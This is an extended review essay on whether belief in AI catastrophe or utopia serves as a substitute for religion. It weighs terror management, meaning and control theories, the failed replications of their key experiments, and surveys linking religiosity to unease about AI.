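# Whether belief in AI catastrophe or AI utopia replaces religion or meets psychological needs: the evidence

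## What it means to say that AI belief replaces religion

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. In *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, Singler and Eiviler (2025) describe how the idea began in small circles of technologists and philosophers, became an academic field with its own institutions, and then reached high-level policy. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement, reproduced by the Christian charity CARE, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI experts signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates.

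People who discuss the risk often state their p(doom), the probability they give to AI bringing about such a catastrophe. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote publicly that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction this decade above ten percent. This p(doom) is a personal judgement, and Gilman sides with a critic who thought Hubinger had no basis for the number. The warnings were years old, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described them as now reaching the mainstream.

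AI utopian belief is the opposite expectation, that advanced AI will end scarcity, disease or death. Its best-known early authors are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) summarises their books, which predict that machine intelligence will very rapidly overtake human intelligence at a moment called the Singularity. They also predict that people will then copy their minds into computers ("mind uploading"), live for ever as software, and even bring back the dead by simulating them. Many who hope for this are transhumanists, members of a movement who believe that reason and technology can overcome human limits on lifespan and ability.

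The same person can hope for an AI utopia and fear an AI catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the most prominent people warning that AI will destroy humanity, yet *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) attributes to him ambitions for humanity that include perfect health and immortality. Belief in utopia and belief in catastrophe still need separate tests, because a promise of endless life and a forecast of early death could hardly do the same thing for someone who is afraid of dying.

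The substitution hypothesis is the claim that people who lack or lose religion take up other beliefs that serve the same psychological functions. Applied to AI, it means that expecting catastrophe or paradise from machines serves some of the psychological functions that expecting judgement or heaven once served.

### Who makes the claim

*Transhumanism is Religion for Atheists*, an article in the American religious magazine First Things, makes the claim most bluntly. It describes transhumanism as a desperate attempt to get the benefits of faith from a materialist worldview, and says that followers are trying to fill a "dark hole left in soul or psyche". Its evidence is a poll that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist organisation, took of its readers, in which 59.88 percent called themselves atheists and 10.78 percent agnostics. Those percentages fit a sample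 of just 167 people, all readers of one website, and nearly three in ten reported a religion or some other belief system. The poll shows that this readership was mostly secular, but it did not measure whether they were trying to fill a psychological need.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, makes a similar argument about technology executives in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025), he told Hendrix that they hold "almost a religious faith" that gives them moral absolution, a sense that their work has meaning and a promise of escape from every limit. "They don't even have to worry about death once the AI shows up," he said. According to Truthdig's review, *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, Becker thinks fear of death drives the whole outlook. In the interview he added another motive,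 in what he called irresponsible psychoanalysing, saying that these people do not feel safe and that no amount of control could ever be enough for them. Terror management theory, theories of meaning and the theory of compensatory control address death, meaning and control respectively, so Becker's remarks are easy to turn into hypotheses. He gave Hendrix no measurements of anyone's anxiety. He also argued, on separate grounds, that AI able to do everything humans do is not coming.

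Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, extends the diagnosis to computing culture as a whole. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he says that this culture keeps reusing religious tropes because humans evolved such patterns to deal with anxiety about life, death and the future. But one of his interviewees, the leading transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, has not replaced his religion. Cannon is a Mormon, and said of the Christian resurrection of the dead and the Singularity, "In my mind they're the same thing".

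Scholars of religion have made the comparison for longer and mostly with different aims. Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books on robotics: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci does not infer that the forecasts are wrong, and his 2010 article asks for public debate about their religious content "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". The article does claim that transhumanist groups serve a religious function by supplying transcendence, meaning and community. It borrows the term "authentic fake" from the historian of religions David Chidester, meaning a fraudulent set of practices that still serves real religious purposes. The evidence consists of texts, organisations and one survey, in which 30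 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. The survey figure measures readership, not whether readers believe the books or need what they offer.

Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich and has done fieldwork among transhumanists and on an online forum where people debate AI risk, is even more reserved. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports a debate in which Singler compared the Singularity to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will lift the chosen up to heaven at the end of the world. But she argued that the issue was how people describe the dangers of AI, not whether those dangers exist. Singler and Eiviler recommend "methodological agnosticism", which means studying a belief without judging whether it is true. Singler told Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that "religion" should not be a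 dirty word when applied to one's own culture. The function she does assign to prophecies of doom is moral criticism of how people behave now. Such criticism is public, and it may not ease the prophet's own fear of death.

Other writers use the comparison with religion to dismiss predictions about AI. Elon Musk has predicted that money will not matter in 2036. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, calls this a salesman's vision of the end times rather than an economic forecast. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) treats AI warnings as an example of one of humanity's oldest cries. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an undergraduate's essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), argues that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel Christian ones, that Christian ones are untrustworthy,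 and that climate scientists therefore deserve more credence than AI researchers. The essay still grants that AI is a risk.

### Who rejects it

People whose belief in AI is described as a replacement for religion mostly reject that description. An article carried by the Oxford Martin School reports that many transhumanists see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment, with a philosophy grounded in reason and evidence. In Geraci's account, the sociologist and transhumanist William Sims Bainbridge regards religion as psychological compensation for things people lack, and expects technology to banish it by supplying those things. On that view, the substitute is religion rather than belief in AI.

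Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford who debated with Singler, accepted that warnings about AI may sound like old prophecies. But he said this was no reason to dismiss them, because AI was already changing warfare, health care and education, The Korea Daily reports. Philip Ball rejects the warnings. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. If Ball is right, people who are more exposed to the industry's message should be more likely to believe it, whatever their religion or state of mind.

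### Resemblance and function

These texts make two different claims. One is that the story of AI resembles an apocalypse in structure, with a corrupt world, a sudden end and a paradise to follow. Anyone can check that by reading. The other is that the belief serves a function for the person who holds it, such as calming a fear or giving life a purpose. Only this second claim is an empirical claim about believers' psychology, so reading the texts can't settle it.

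AI belief's resemblance to religion is weak evidence that it serves the same function, because the resemblance has several other possible causes. Singler and Eiviler note that people who profess no religion still think with images inherited from their culture, and use them when something is hard to describe. Geraci makes a similar argument from history. He attributes Western hopes of uploading minds to a long Judaeo-Christian tradition, and points out that a different story about robots developed in Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow objects to share in the sacred. Inheritance of this sort would produce differences between countries, but not necessarily between anxious and contented engineers in the same office.

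Apocalyptic language is also used about subjects other than AI. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* reports that newspaper articles mentioning the apocalypse turned mainly to the environment in the 2010s. Almost three times as many articles linked it to disease in the first four years of the 2020s as in the whole previous decade, and in 2023 more linked it to AI than to nuclear weapons for the first time. If such language were enough to show that a belief replaces religion, fear of COVID-19 would count as a replacement too.

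A belief can also serve the same psychological function as religion without resembling it. According to compensatory control theory, government and science are among the things that can restore a sense of order, though neither involves a last judgement.

### Three testable versions

The claim about function is really three claims, and evidence for one of them may be silent on the others.

The prevalence claim is that people without religion are more likely to believe in AI catastrophe or utopia. It predicts that in a sample of the general public, less religious people will report a higher p(doom) or stronger utopian hopes. The claim fails if the two groups do not differ, or if religious people are more fearful or hopeful. It would also matter much less if the gap disappeared among people of the same age, sex, education and familiarity with computing, since engineers may be both more secular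 and better informed about AI. Individual examples are weak evidence either way. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* (2026) reports that Christians have begun to weigh in on the threat, which shows that the topic interests some Christians but not what proportion. Even if a gap were well established, it might not reflect a psychological need, since a person who trusts God to decide how the world ends has less reason to expect a machine to end it.

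The motive claim is that unmet needs cause people to adopt the belief. If so, people who fear death, search for meaning or feel powerless should be more likely to adopt the belief later, and an experiment that heightens the need should strengthen the belief. Large, careful experiments that heighten the need without strengthening the belief would count against the claim. So would evidence that the distress came after the belief, which is plausible for AI existential risk because learning that one may soon die is upsetting.

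The relief claim is that the belief eases the need. If it is true, converts should become less afraid of death, or find more meaning in life, than before, and persuading people of the belief should make them calmer. Evidence that believers grow more distressed would count against it. The claim fits utopian belief well, because that belief offers a way to avoid death, but it fits belief in AI existential risk poorly, at least where fear of death is concerned. A defender can reply that expecting catastrophe still gives people a mission and companions, which would match Geraci's list, but must then specify in advance that meaning and loneliness are the outcomes to measure.

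Either the motive claim or the relief claim can also be true without the other. Someone may turn to a belief for comfort and find none, or draw comfort from a belief adopted because the arguments seemed good. A single survey can't test the two claims together, because they fit any result. If believers are more anxious than other people, anxiety could have driven them to the belief; if they are calmer, the belief could have relieved their anxiety; and if there is no difference, the two effects could have cancelled out. Testing the claims requires following people over time or running an experiment.

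### Measuring religiosity and reading the results

Researchers measure religiosity with at least four kinds of question: whether people believe in God, how often they attend services, which religion they belong to, if any, and how important religion is in their lives. A person can count as religious by one measure and not by another. Geraci cites Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, whose acquaintances regularly assured him that Japanese religion no longer existed while religious ideas and activities went on around them. Such people would count as secular if asked about affiliation, but might not if asked about practice. People who attend services also get regular company, so a link between attendance and fear of AI might be due to the company rather than the religion. Questions about present religion also don't distinguish people who left a faith from people who never had one, although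 only the loss of a faith could leave a "dark hole".

Four statistical terms recur in this research. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. A regression coefficient is the average difference in an outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in one factor when the other factors in the analysis stay fixed. If, among people of equal age and education, each extra point on a religiosity scale went with a p(doom) two percentage points lower, the coefficient would be −2. Mediation means that one factor affects another through a third, for example if losing religion lowers a person's sense of meaning and the lack of meaning encourages belief about AI. Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so researchers studying believers'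 anxiety would have to state beforehand whether they expect believers to be more anxious or less.

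## Three psychological theories and how well they have held up

Psychologists developed theories about fear of death, the need for meaning and the need for control long before anyone applied them to beliefs about AI. The theories predict which people will expect an AI utopia or catastrophe, and under what circumstances. The experiments behind them mostly concern religion or patriotism, and other laboratories failed to replicate some of the best-known results.

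### Terror management theory

Terror management theory holds that people cling to shared beliefs partly to contain their fear of death. Its founders took the idea from the anthropologist Ernest Becker. According to *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990), human intelligence allows people to foresee their own death, and that knowledge could paralyse them with terror. To survive, a culture had to keep its members calm. It did this with a worldview, a shared picture of reality that gives the universe order and meaning, sets standards for a valuable life, and promises some kind of immortality to those who meet them. A person's protection from the terror therefore depends on believing both that the worldview is true and that they live up to its standards. The theory calls the second belief self-esteem.

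The immortality can be literal or symbolic. Literal immortality means surviving death, as a soul or perhaps through technology. Symbolic immortality means living on through children, achievements or a group that outlasts its members. In *Death anxiety and religion*, a review of the research, Jong (2020) points out that many religions offer both, which on this theory makes them especially attractive.

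Nobody can prove a worldview, so people depend on others to agree with it. Greenberg and colleagues therefore predicted that if a worldview protects people from the fear of death, people who have just thought about death should need it more. They should warm to those who share it and turn against those who reject it. Psychologists call the reminder mortality salience and the reaction worldview defence.

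In one of the 1990 experiments, 46 Christian students filled in a packet of questionnaires. Half the packets ended with two extra questions, about what would happen to the students as they physically died and what emotions the thought aroused. All the students then rated two strangers, one Christian and one Jewish, from forms the strangers had supposedly completed. Students who had not written about death liked the two about equally, giving the Christian 27.7 points and the Jewish stranger 28.9. Those who had written about death preferred the Christian, by 30.3 points to 26.5.

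In the later standard version, the control group writes about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. Everyone then does an unrelated task, because theorists think that people at first push thoughts of death away, and that these thoughts affect attitudes only after leaving conscious attention. Finally, participants might read one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The more they prefer the first essay's author, the stronger their worldview defence.

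The procedure does not aim to frighten anyone, and in early experiments it left people's reported mood unchanged. Jong therefore sees a gap between the experiments and any claim that fear of death makes people believe things. Likewise, if writing about death made people more hopeful about mind uploading without making them afraid, the result would only partly support critics who say such hopes come from fear.

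### Why extinction is a problem for the theory

AI utopian belief fits terror management theory well, because it offers literal immortality without God. The theory therefore predicts that reminders of death will strengthen such hopes, though not in everyone. A devout Christian who has just thought about death should believe more firmly in heaven and may think worse of mind uploading, while an atheist with faith in technology should become keener on it. In most of the experiments Jong reviewed, people did pursue literal immortality in ways that matched what they already believed. In one, affirming that medicine could extend life indefinitely seemed to weaken the effects of a death reminder on atheists.

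Belief in AI existential risk is much harder for the theory to explain. Someone who dies an ordinary death leaves behind children, work, a nation or a church. A psychology textbook from the University of Wyoming describes the comfort of belonging to something "important and enduring", but nothing human would endure after extinction. A person who comes to expect extinction within ten years has an earlier death to fear and loses the consolation of being remembered.

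The theory therefore predicts that members of the public should state a lower p(doom) and think less of people who warn about AI after writing about their own death. It predicts the reverse in groups that already treat AI risk as a central truth, because the warning is part of their worldview and a reminder of death should make them defend it. That would explain why believers stay in these groups, but not why they joined.

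Defenders of the theory could argue that trying to save humanity from extinction is a heroic role, which might give believers enough self-esteem to outweigh the loss. If so, people who work on AI safety should fear death less than people who give the same p(doom) but can do nothing about it.

Having fellow believers might also help, since Greenberg and colleagues argue that agreement from others makes people more confident in their beliefs and in themselves. If so, believers with friends in the movement should be calmer than readers who reached the same conclusion alone. But a community that expects to die with everyone else can't offer symbolic immortality, unless its members regard the machines as humanity's descendants.

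Some believers may also hope for rescue. Christians who expect the Rapture expect to be spared the disaster that follows, and a person who thinks AI could kill everyone may also think a safe AI would abolish death. Someone with a p(doom) of ten percent can still hope for that outcome. If so, the same people should often both fear AI catastrophe and believe in AI utopia, and reminders of death should not raise p(doom) among those who consider catastrophe nearly certain.

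Each of these replies leads to a prediction that could fail, but only if researchers choose it in advance. Otherwise nothing can count against the theory, because theorists can say that a believer without a heroic role has a community, or that one without a community secretly hopes for rescue. The theory already has this flexibility because it holds that people are very good at denying death, so a theorist can say that anyone who reports no fear of it is afraid unconsciously. Jong also finds it unclear what the theory should predict when believers think about other people's religions. They might reject a rival faith or welcome any promise of an afterlife. In one experiment, Christians who had thought about death believed more in shamanic spirits, but in a later and more direct test, Christians and Muslims denied other faiths more firmly. Theorists could claim either result as a success, and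 could do the same whether a Christian welcomed or rejected mind uploading.

### Meaning and control

Research on meaning concerns a different need, the need to feel that one's life has meaning. When something threatens that feeling, people should become more open to beliefs that could restore it. Psychologists call the feeling "presence of meaning" and actively looking for meaning "search for meaning". They measure the two on separate scales because someone who already finds life meaningful may still be looking for more.

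The psychologist Clay Routledge tested this by having people read an essay about how small and fleeting an individual is in the universe. According to the Templeton Foundation's *UFO conspiracies, magical thinking and the need for meaning*, nonbelievers who read it became more open to magical ideas about extraterrestrials than a control group did. Routledge's team also developed a measure of people's need for meaning and found that it predicted supernatural belief more reliably than anything else they measured. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong either finding is.

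If religious people do tend to have a stronger need for meaning, that counts against the substitution hypothesis. Nonreligious people would then need meaning less on average, and many may have no "dark hole" to fill. Routledge said that some people "just honestly don't care for the most part". The hypothesis might still apply to nonbelievers who want meaning and lack it, but they could be a small minority.

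Both kinds of AI belief give a person a place in a very large story, so people who are searching for meaning should be more likely to adopt either. Whether the belief then makes their lives feel more meaningful should depend on whether they act on it. Helping to bring about a utopia gives them a purpose, and campaigning urgently against extinction could also make life feel more meaningful. Waiting for a utopia provides little purpose, and merely expecting extinction could make pursuing a career or having a child seem pointless. The theory therefore predicts more presence of meaning among activists than among people who only worry. As with anxiety, a single survey could not show whether a lack of meaning came before the belief or after it.

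Compensatory control theory holds that randomness is uncomfortable, so people who feel unable to control their own lives look for order in an outside power, such as God or the government. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic experiment, which the psychologist Aaron Kay and colleagues published in 2008. Participants who remembered an event they had not controlled then reported stronger belief in a God who controls events. The effect disappeared when the researchers described God as a creator instead.

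If that distinction holds for AI, people who feel powerless should be drawn more to a benevolent AI that runs the world than to one that only makes everyone rich. They might also prefer forecasts in which progress follows a fixed timetable. In another experiment that Hoogeveen and colleagues cite, a threat to people's sense of control made them favour a predictable version of evolutionary theory over a random one.

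Belief in a hostile superintelligence would offer little comfort, since such a system would permanently take control away from humanity. The simplest prediction is again that people would resist the belief. A defender of the theory could reply that one known enemy is easier to bear than many random dangers, and could cite studies that link low control with belief in conspiracies. But if a kind ruler, a cruel ruler and an explanation alone can all restore order, almost any belief would count as compensation. A narrower prediction would be that people who fear AI and feel powerless will put more trust in whoever promises to control it, whether a government or an AI company.

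### Repeating the experiments on death

The evidence for terror management theory looked strong for about two decades. Jong cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 277 effects, only eight of which concerned religion. The average effect was larger than is usual in social psychology.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) was a much larger test of one classic result. In it, 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment with more than 2,200 participants. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. About half the laboratories followed a protocol that several of the original authors had helped to prepare, while the rest developed their own without expert advice. Klein and colleagues wanted to know whether the advice helped, but they could not find out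 because neither group of laboratories reproduced the effect.

The overall effect size was g = 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Here g is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, a standard measure of how widely scores spread. With a difference of 0.07, someone who wrote about death would show more worldview defence than someone who wrote about television in about 52 out of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 by chance. The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and it includes zero.

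Defenders of the theory objected to the timing and the analysis. The laboratories ran the study between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election as president, and at least one of the original authors had said they would not run it then. Later, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (a founder of the theory) argued that the project had broken its preregistered rule of at least 40 participants in each condition. They found a significant effect when they dropped the laboratories that fell short.

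Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under both sides' rules using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With 2,211 participants, the hypothesis of no effect predicted the data about ten times better than the hypothesis that all laboratories shared the same positive effect. The defenders' rules cut the sample to between 225 and 699 people, depending on whether the analysis also left out people who were not white and American-born or did not identify strongly with America. The estimated effect then rose to between 0.08 and 0.18, but every interval still included zero and the Bayes factors favoured neither side clearly. Of 45 ways to select the data, 43 favoured no effect, and the other two favoured an effect by less than two to one. Accepting the defenders' objection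 about sample size therefore leaves too few people to decide the matter, and no reanalysis can answer the objection about the election.

A failure like this could mean that writing about death does not bring death to mind, or that it does but does not change attitudes. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the first possibility by repeating a 2012 experiment by Trafimow and Hughes. About 3,400 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries wrote about either death or dental pain. Some then filled in missing letters in words such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more death words out of a possible six (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.29), or roughly one extra death word for every six people. On the original experiment's task, making words from a set of letters, the difference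 was only 0.06.

Some students read an article about a renovated hotel between the writing and the word task. In the group that had written about death, this delay reduced the number of completed death words by 0.20 on average, in line with what Trafimow and Hughes had found. Terror management theorists had expected thoughts of death to come back more strongly after a delay, which is why so many of their experiments include one. So the replication supports the claim that the procedure reminds people of death, but contradicts the theory's account of how a delay affects those thoughts. The students took part during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when they may already have been thinking about death.

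Rife and colleagues did not measure worldview defence. They suggest that the usual reminder of death may be too weak to change attitudes even if the theory is correct, which would explain the failure of Many Labs 4. But it would also make decades of published successes harder to explain, since most of them used much the same reminder on far fewer people.

Selective publication could account for many of those successes. Journals prefer positive results, and a small study gets one only if the effect in its sample happens to be large, so the published average is too high. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, applied several corrections for this bias to between 643 and 825 studies, with conflicting results. They concluded that some studies had probably detected real effects but that many individual findings might be spurious. They recommended that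 future replications assume a correlation of 0.18 and follow expert guidance strictly. That correlation corresponds to a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations, more than twice the upper limit in Many Labs 4.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic's blog post about the same data, is much harsher. It starts from Chen and colleagues' estimate that the successful studies had an average power of 19 to 25 percent, which means that an exact repeat would succeed at most about one time in four. After allowing for unpublished failures, the critic estimated the average power of all studies at 11 percent, with a lower limit of 5 percent. Chance alone would produce a success rate of 5 percent, so the critic could not rule out that every published success was a false positive. Fifteen results in the same analysis were too strong to come from luck or selective reporting. They could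 be genuine or the product of errors or fraud, and it is too early to reject the theory until someone repeats those studies.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, also failed to reproduce the basic effect in a series of experiments, though they could not rule out problems with recruiting people online. A narrower version of the theory, that a reminder of death makes people follow whatever social norm is on their minds, has done somewhat better. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects*, pooled 64 results and found an effect of g = 0.34, again with signs of publication bias. If this version is right, a reminder of death could raise an engineer's p(doom) in an office where everyone worries about AI and lower it in one where everyone dismisses the worry, because the engineer would be conforming to colleagues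 rather than replacing a belief in heaven.

The average study in this literature had about 28 people per condition, but Chen and colleagues recommend 200. An experiment on death reminders and p(doom) would need at least 200 per condition for a result in either direction to be informative.

### Fear of death and religious belief

The claim that AI belief replaces religion by calming the fear of death assumes that religion itself has much to do with that fear. *The religious correlates of death anxiety*, a meta-analysis by Jong, Ross and colleagues, covered 202 correlations from 100 studies. Of these, 106 were not significant, 60 showed that more religious people were less afraid of death, and 36 showed that they were more afraid. The average correlation was −0.06, so religiosity accounted for less than half of one percent of the differences in people's death anxiety.

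The average could be near zero because the relationship is curved. If fear pushes doubters towards religion, and firm faith then relieves the fear, anxiety should be highest among uncertain people and lower among both the devout and the firmly irreligious. Only 11 of the studies reported the statistics needed to check for a curve, and eight of those clearly supported one. Newer data from 14 samples in 11 countries give weaker support. Only China, Japan, South Korea and the United States had enough nonbelievers for a proper test. The curve appeared in all of them except Japan, but it generally explained less than 5 percent of the differences in belief in an afterlife.

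If the curve is real, undecided people fear death most, so a new belief would have more fear to relieve in them than in committed atheists. A defender of the theory could say that committed atheists are calm because they have already found a substitute for religion. To support this, researchers would have to show that atheists with no substitute belief fear death more than atheists who expect technology to save them.

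Studies that follow people over time give the idea a little more support. In one New Zealand study, people who had suffered a loss such as the death of a loved one were more religious six years later, but people who had gone through equally distressing events unrelated to death were not. In another, belief in God rose after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, but only among people who lived in the region or were personally affected by the disaster. However, in surveys from six countries, people who had almost died were no more likely than others to believe in an afterlife, and bereavement was associated with stronger belief only in the United States.

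Experiments have also had mixed results. In the earliest, which predates terror management theory, Osarchuk and Tatz showed people scenes of death with funereal music and exaggerated mortality statistics. Those who already believed in an afterlife believed in it more strongly afterward, but nonbelievers did not change, and neither did people who were told to expect electric shocks. Several later experiments also strengthened religious belief among believers, though others did not. Among nonreligious people, reminders of death left belief unchanged in some studies and lowered it in others. One study found an increase among agnostics but not among atheists.

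Jong concludes that if fear of death motivates religion, it does so "subtly, weakly, and sporadically". An AI belief that replaced religion in easing this fear would therefore take over only a small function. The fear could still matter a great deal to a few people, which an average would not reveal.

### Repeating the experiment on control

Kay's experiment on belief in a controlling God had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, ran a preregistered replication with 829 participants, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. Each person described a recent positive event that they had controlled either completely or not at all, then rated their belief in a controlling God on a seven-point scale. In the Netherlands the average was 2.55 after people recalled having no control and 2.76 after they recalled having complete control, the opposite of the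 prediction. In the United States the average was 3.37 after recalling no control and 3.20 after recalling complete control. The Bayes factors favoured no effect by about five to one in the Netherlands and eleven to one in the United States. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Hoogeveen study as the only replication of Kay's experiment and records it as a failure.

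The memory task also failed to lower participants' sense of control over their lives, so the experiment can't show how people respond when that sense falls. Participants reported far less control over the event in one condition than in the other, but they felt equally in control of their lives afterwards. Kay and colleagues had checked the task in a separate study, reasoning that people who had just affirmed their belief in God would already feel better. That can't explain the new result, because belief in God did not rise either. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that asking for a positive memory may have weakened the task.

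Results from other research on the theory have been more favourable. A meta-analysis of 55 studies found that threats to control correlated on average at 0.24 with various ways of seeking order, though a later correction for publication bias lowered this to about 0.19. Hoogeveen and colleagues also found support for the effect when they pooled the original study with seven earlier studies that had tested belief in a controlling God as part of larger designs. But most of those studies were very small, so the failed preregistered replication deserves more weight on the specific question of belief in a controlling God.

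One result in the replication did fit the theory. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, with a rank correlation of −0.14, compared with −0.01 in the Netherlands. Hoogeveen and colleagues had expected the countries to differ, because religion is less common in the Netherlands and its stronger welfare state offers another source of security. A link between powerlessness and hope in a benevolent AI might also be small and vary from country to country. Causation could also run in the other direction, since a person who expects machines to take over the future has a reason to feel less in control of it.

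## Surveys comparing religious and nonreligious people's fear of AI

If fear of AI fills a gap left by religion, nonreligious people should be more afraid of AI than religious people. This prevalence claim is the easiest version of the substitution hypothesis to test, because it requires no experiment. Researchers in several countries have surveyed the public about both subjects, and most found either that religious people were slightly more worried or that religion made little difference.

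These surveys measure different things. Unease about AI is a feeling, and people can have it about fake photographs or robot nurses without expecting a disaster. Perceived threat is a judgement that AI endangers something important. A forecast of extinction is a belief that people can express as a probability, called p(doom), and may hold without much feeling. Critics who call AI doom a replacement for the Last Judgement are talking about the forecast, but nearly all the evidence on religion concerns unease or threat.

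### Unease and perceived threat

*God or the Machine?* (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans about their religiosity and their anxiety about AI. People who were more religious tended to be more anxious. It then surveyed 411 religious Americans about how much they saw AI as a threat, and again those who were more religious had more negative attitudes. The American survey left out atheists, so it compared only devout and lukewarm believers. Its result still fits poorly with the substitution hypothesis. Lukewarm believers presumably get less from their religion, so they should have had more need of a substitute, yet they saw AI as less of a threat.

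In the American sample, the researchers also tested three possible explanations for the relationship between religion and dislike of AI. One was the belief that God created humans in his own image, which might make a thinking machine look like a counterfeit. Another was aversion to playing God, a dislike of people interfering with things seen as belonging to God or nature. The third was moral progressivism, a liberal outlook on moral questions. They concluded that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may shape the relationship.

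None of these explanations involves a fear of death or a lack of meaning. If they are right, religious people's unease about AI comes from their religion's teachings and whom they identify with, so it is a product of religion rather than a replacement for it. The evidence for the explanations is weaker than for the correlation, because a single survey can't establish which attitude came first. For example, someone who already dislikes AI may be more likely to accuse its makers of playing God.

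*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 1,330 American adults how worried they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, about eight possible results of AI. The eight included election fakes, telephone scams, the loss of a satisfying job, a robot that recommends cancer treatment and robots that become conscious, but not human extinction. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of religiosity was associated with 0.08 more points of concern, so the most religious people scored about half a point higher than the least religious when the other factors in the analysis were equal. For comparison, women scored 0.27 points higher than men. Religiosity had no clear relationship with support for developing AI further, or with whether people thought its benefits outweighed its risks.

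The half-point gap between religious and secular people depends on which other factors the analysis included. Palm and colleagues controlled for trust in science and use of tools such as ChatGPT, both of which were associated with less concern. If religious Americans trust science less or use AI less, these controls removed part of the reason for their unease, and the full gap is wider than half a point. But the table of results has no entry for age. Older Americans tend to be more religious, and earlier surveys found them less keen on AI, so age may explain some of the gap.

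The answer can also depend on how researchers measure religion. Palm and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Polish university students by Kozak and Fel, in which strongly religious students seemed more prone to fear of AI than nonreligious or neutral ones. But when Fel and Kozak (2025) compared Christians, non-Christians and nonbelievers, Christians had moderate and slightly positive emotions about AI, while nonbelievers' emotions were the most varied and the most intense. Both results could be right, since a person can be a Christian without being strongly religious. The second result is also compatible with the substitution hypothesis. If nonbelievers' feelings vary more, the most frightened people could be mostly secular even when the typical nonbeliever is no more frightened than the typical Christian.

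A defender of the hypothesis could argue that religious people's unease about AI supports it. If AI competes with God as a source of answers and order, believers should dislike it as they would a rival faith. But this differs from the critics' claim that fear of AI replaces religion, because the fearful people would be those who had kept their religion. The argument also implies that devout people will avoid taking guidance from AI.

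### Asking AI for moral advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports evidence against that prediction from two preregistered American studies, carried out in March and September 2025 with 695 people altogether. Participants reported how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, prayed and attended religious services. Those who practised their religion more often also tended to ask a chatbot more often, with correlations of 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second. When people rated how religious they were, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.27. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social standing and politics, each extra point on the seven-point scale of religious practice was associated with 0.30 more points of advice-seeking in both studies.

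Much of the relationship seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice. People who practised their religion more also sought advice more often from 13 sources unrelated to AI or religion. When Zheng and colleagues considered several explanations together, this habit accounted for about 70 percent of the relationship in the first study and 45 percent in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in each. Respect for authority and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike, measured only in the second study, did not clearly explain any more of the relationship.

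These correlations may be somewhat too high. Participants rated prayer, attendance, asking AI and asking other sources on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", so people who tend to choose high frequencies for everything would raise the correlations. The question asking participants how religious they were had different answer labels, which may be why its correlations were lower.

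The second study also asked how easily participants could get moral advice from other sources. The relationship between religious practice and asking AI was stronger among people with many alternatives than among people with few. The opposite should be true if religious people were using AI to replace guidance they lacked. Zheng and colleagues quote Geraci's remark that a world without gods has "plenty of room for substitutes", but in their samples religious people were more likely than nonreligious people to consult AI.

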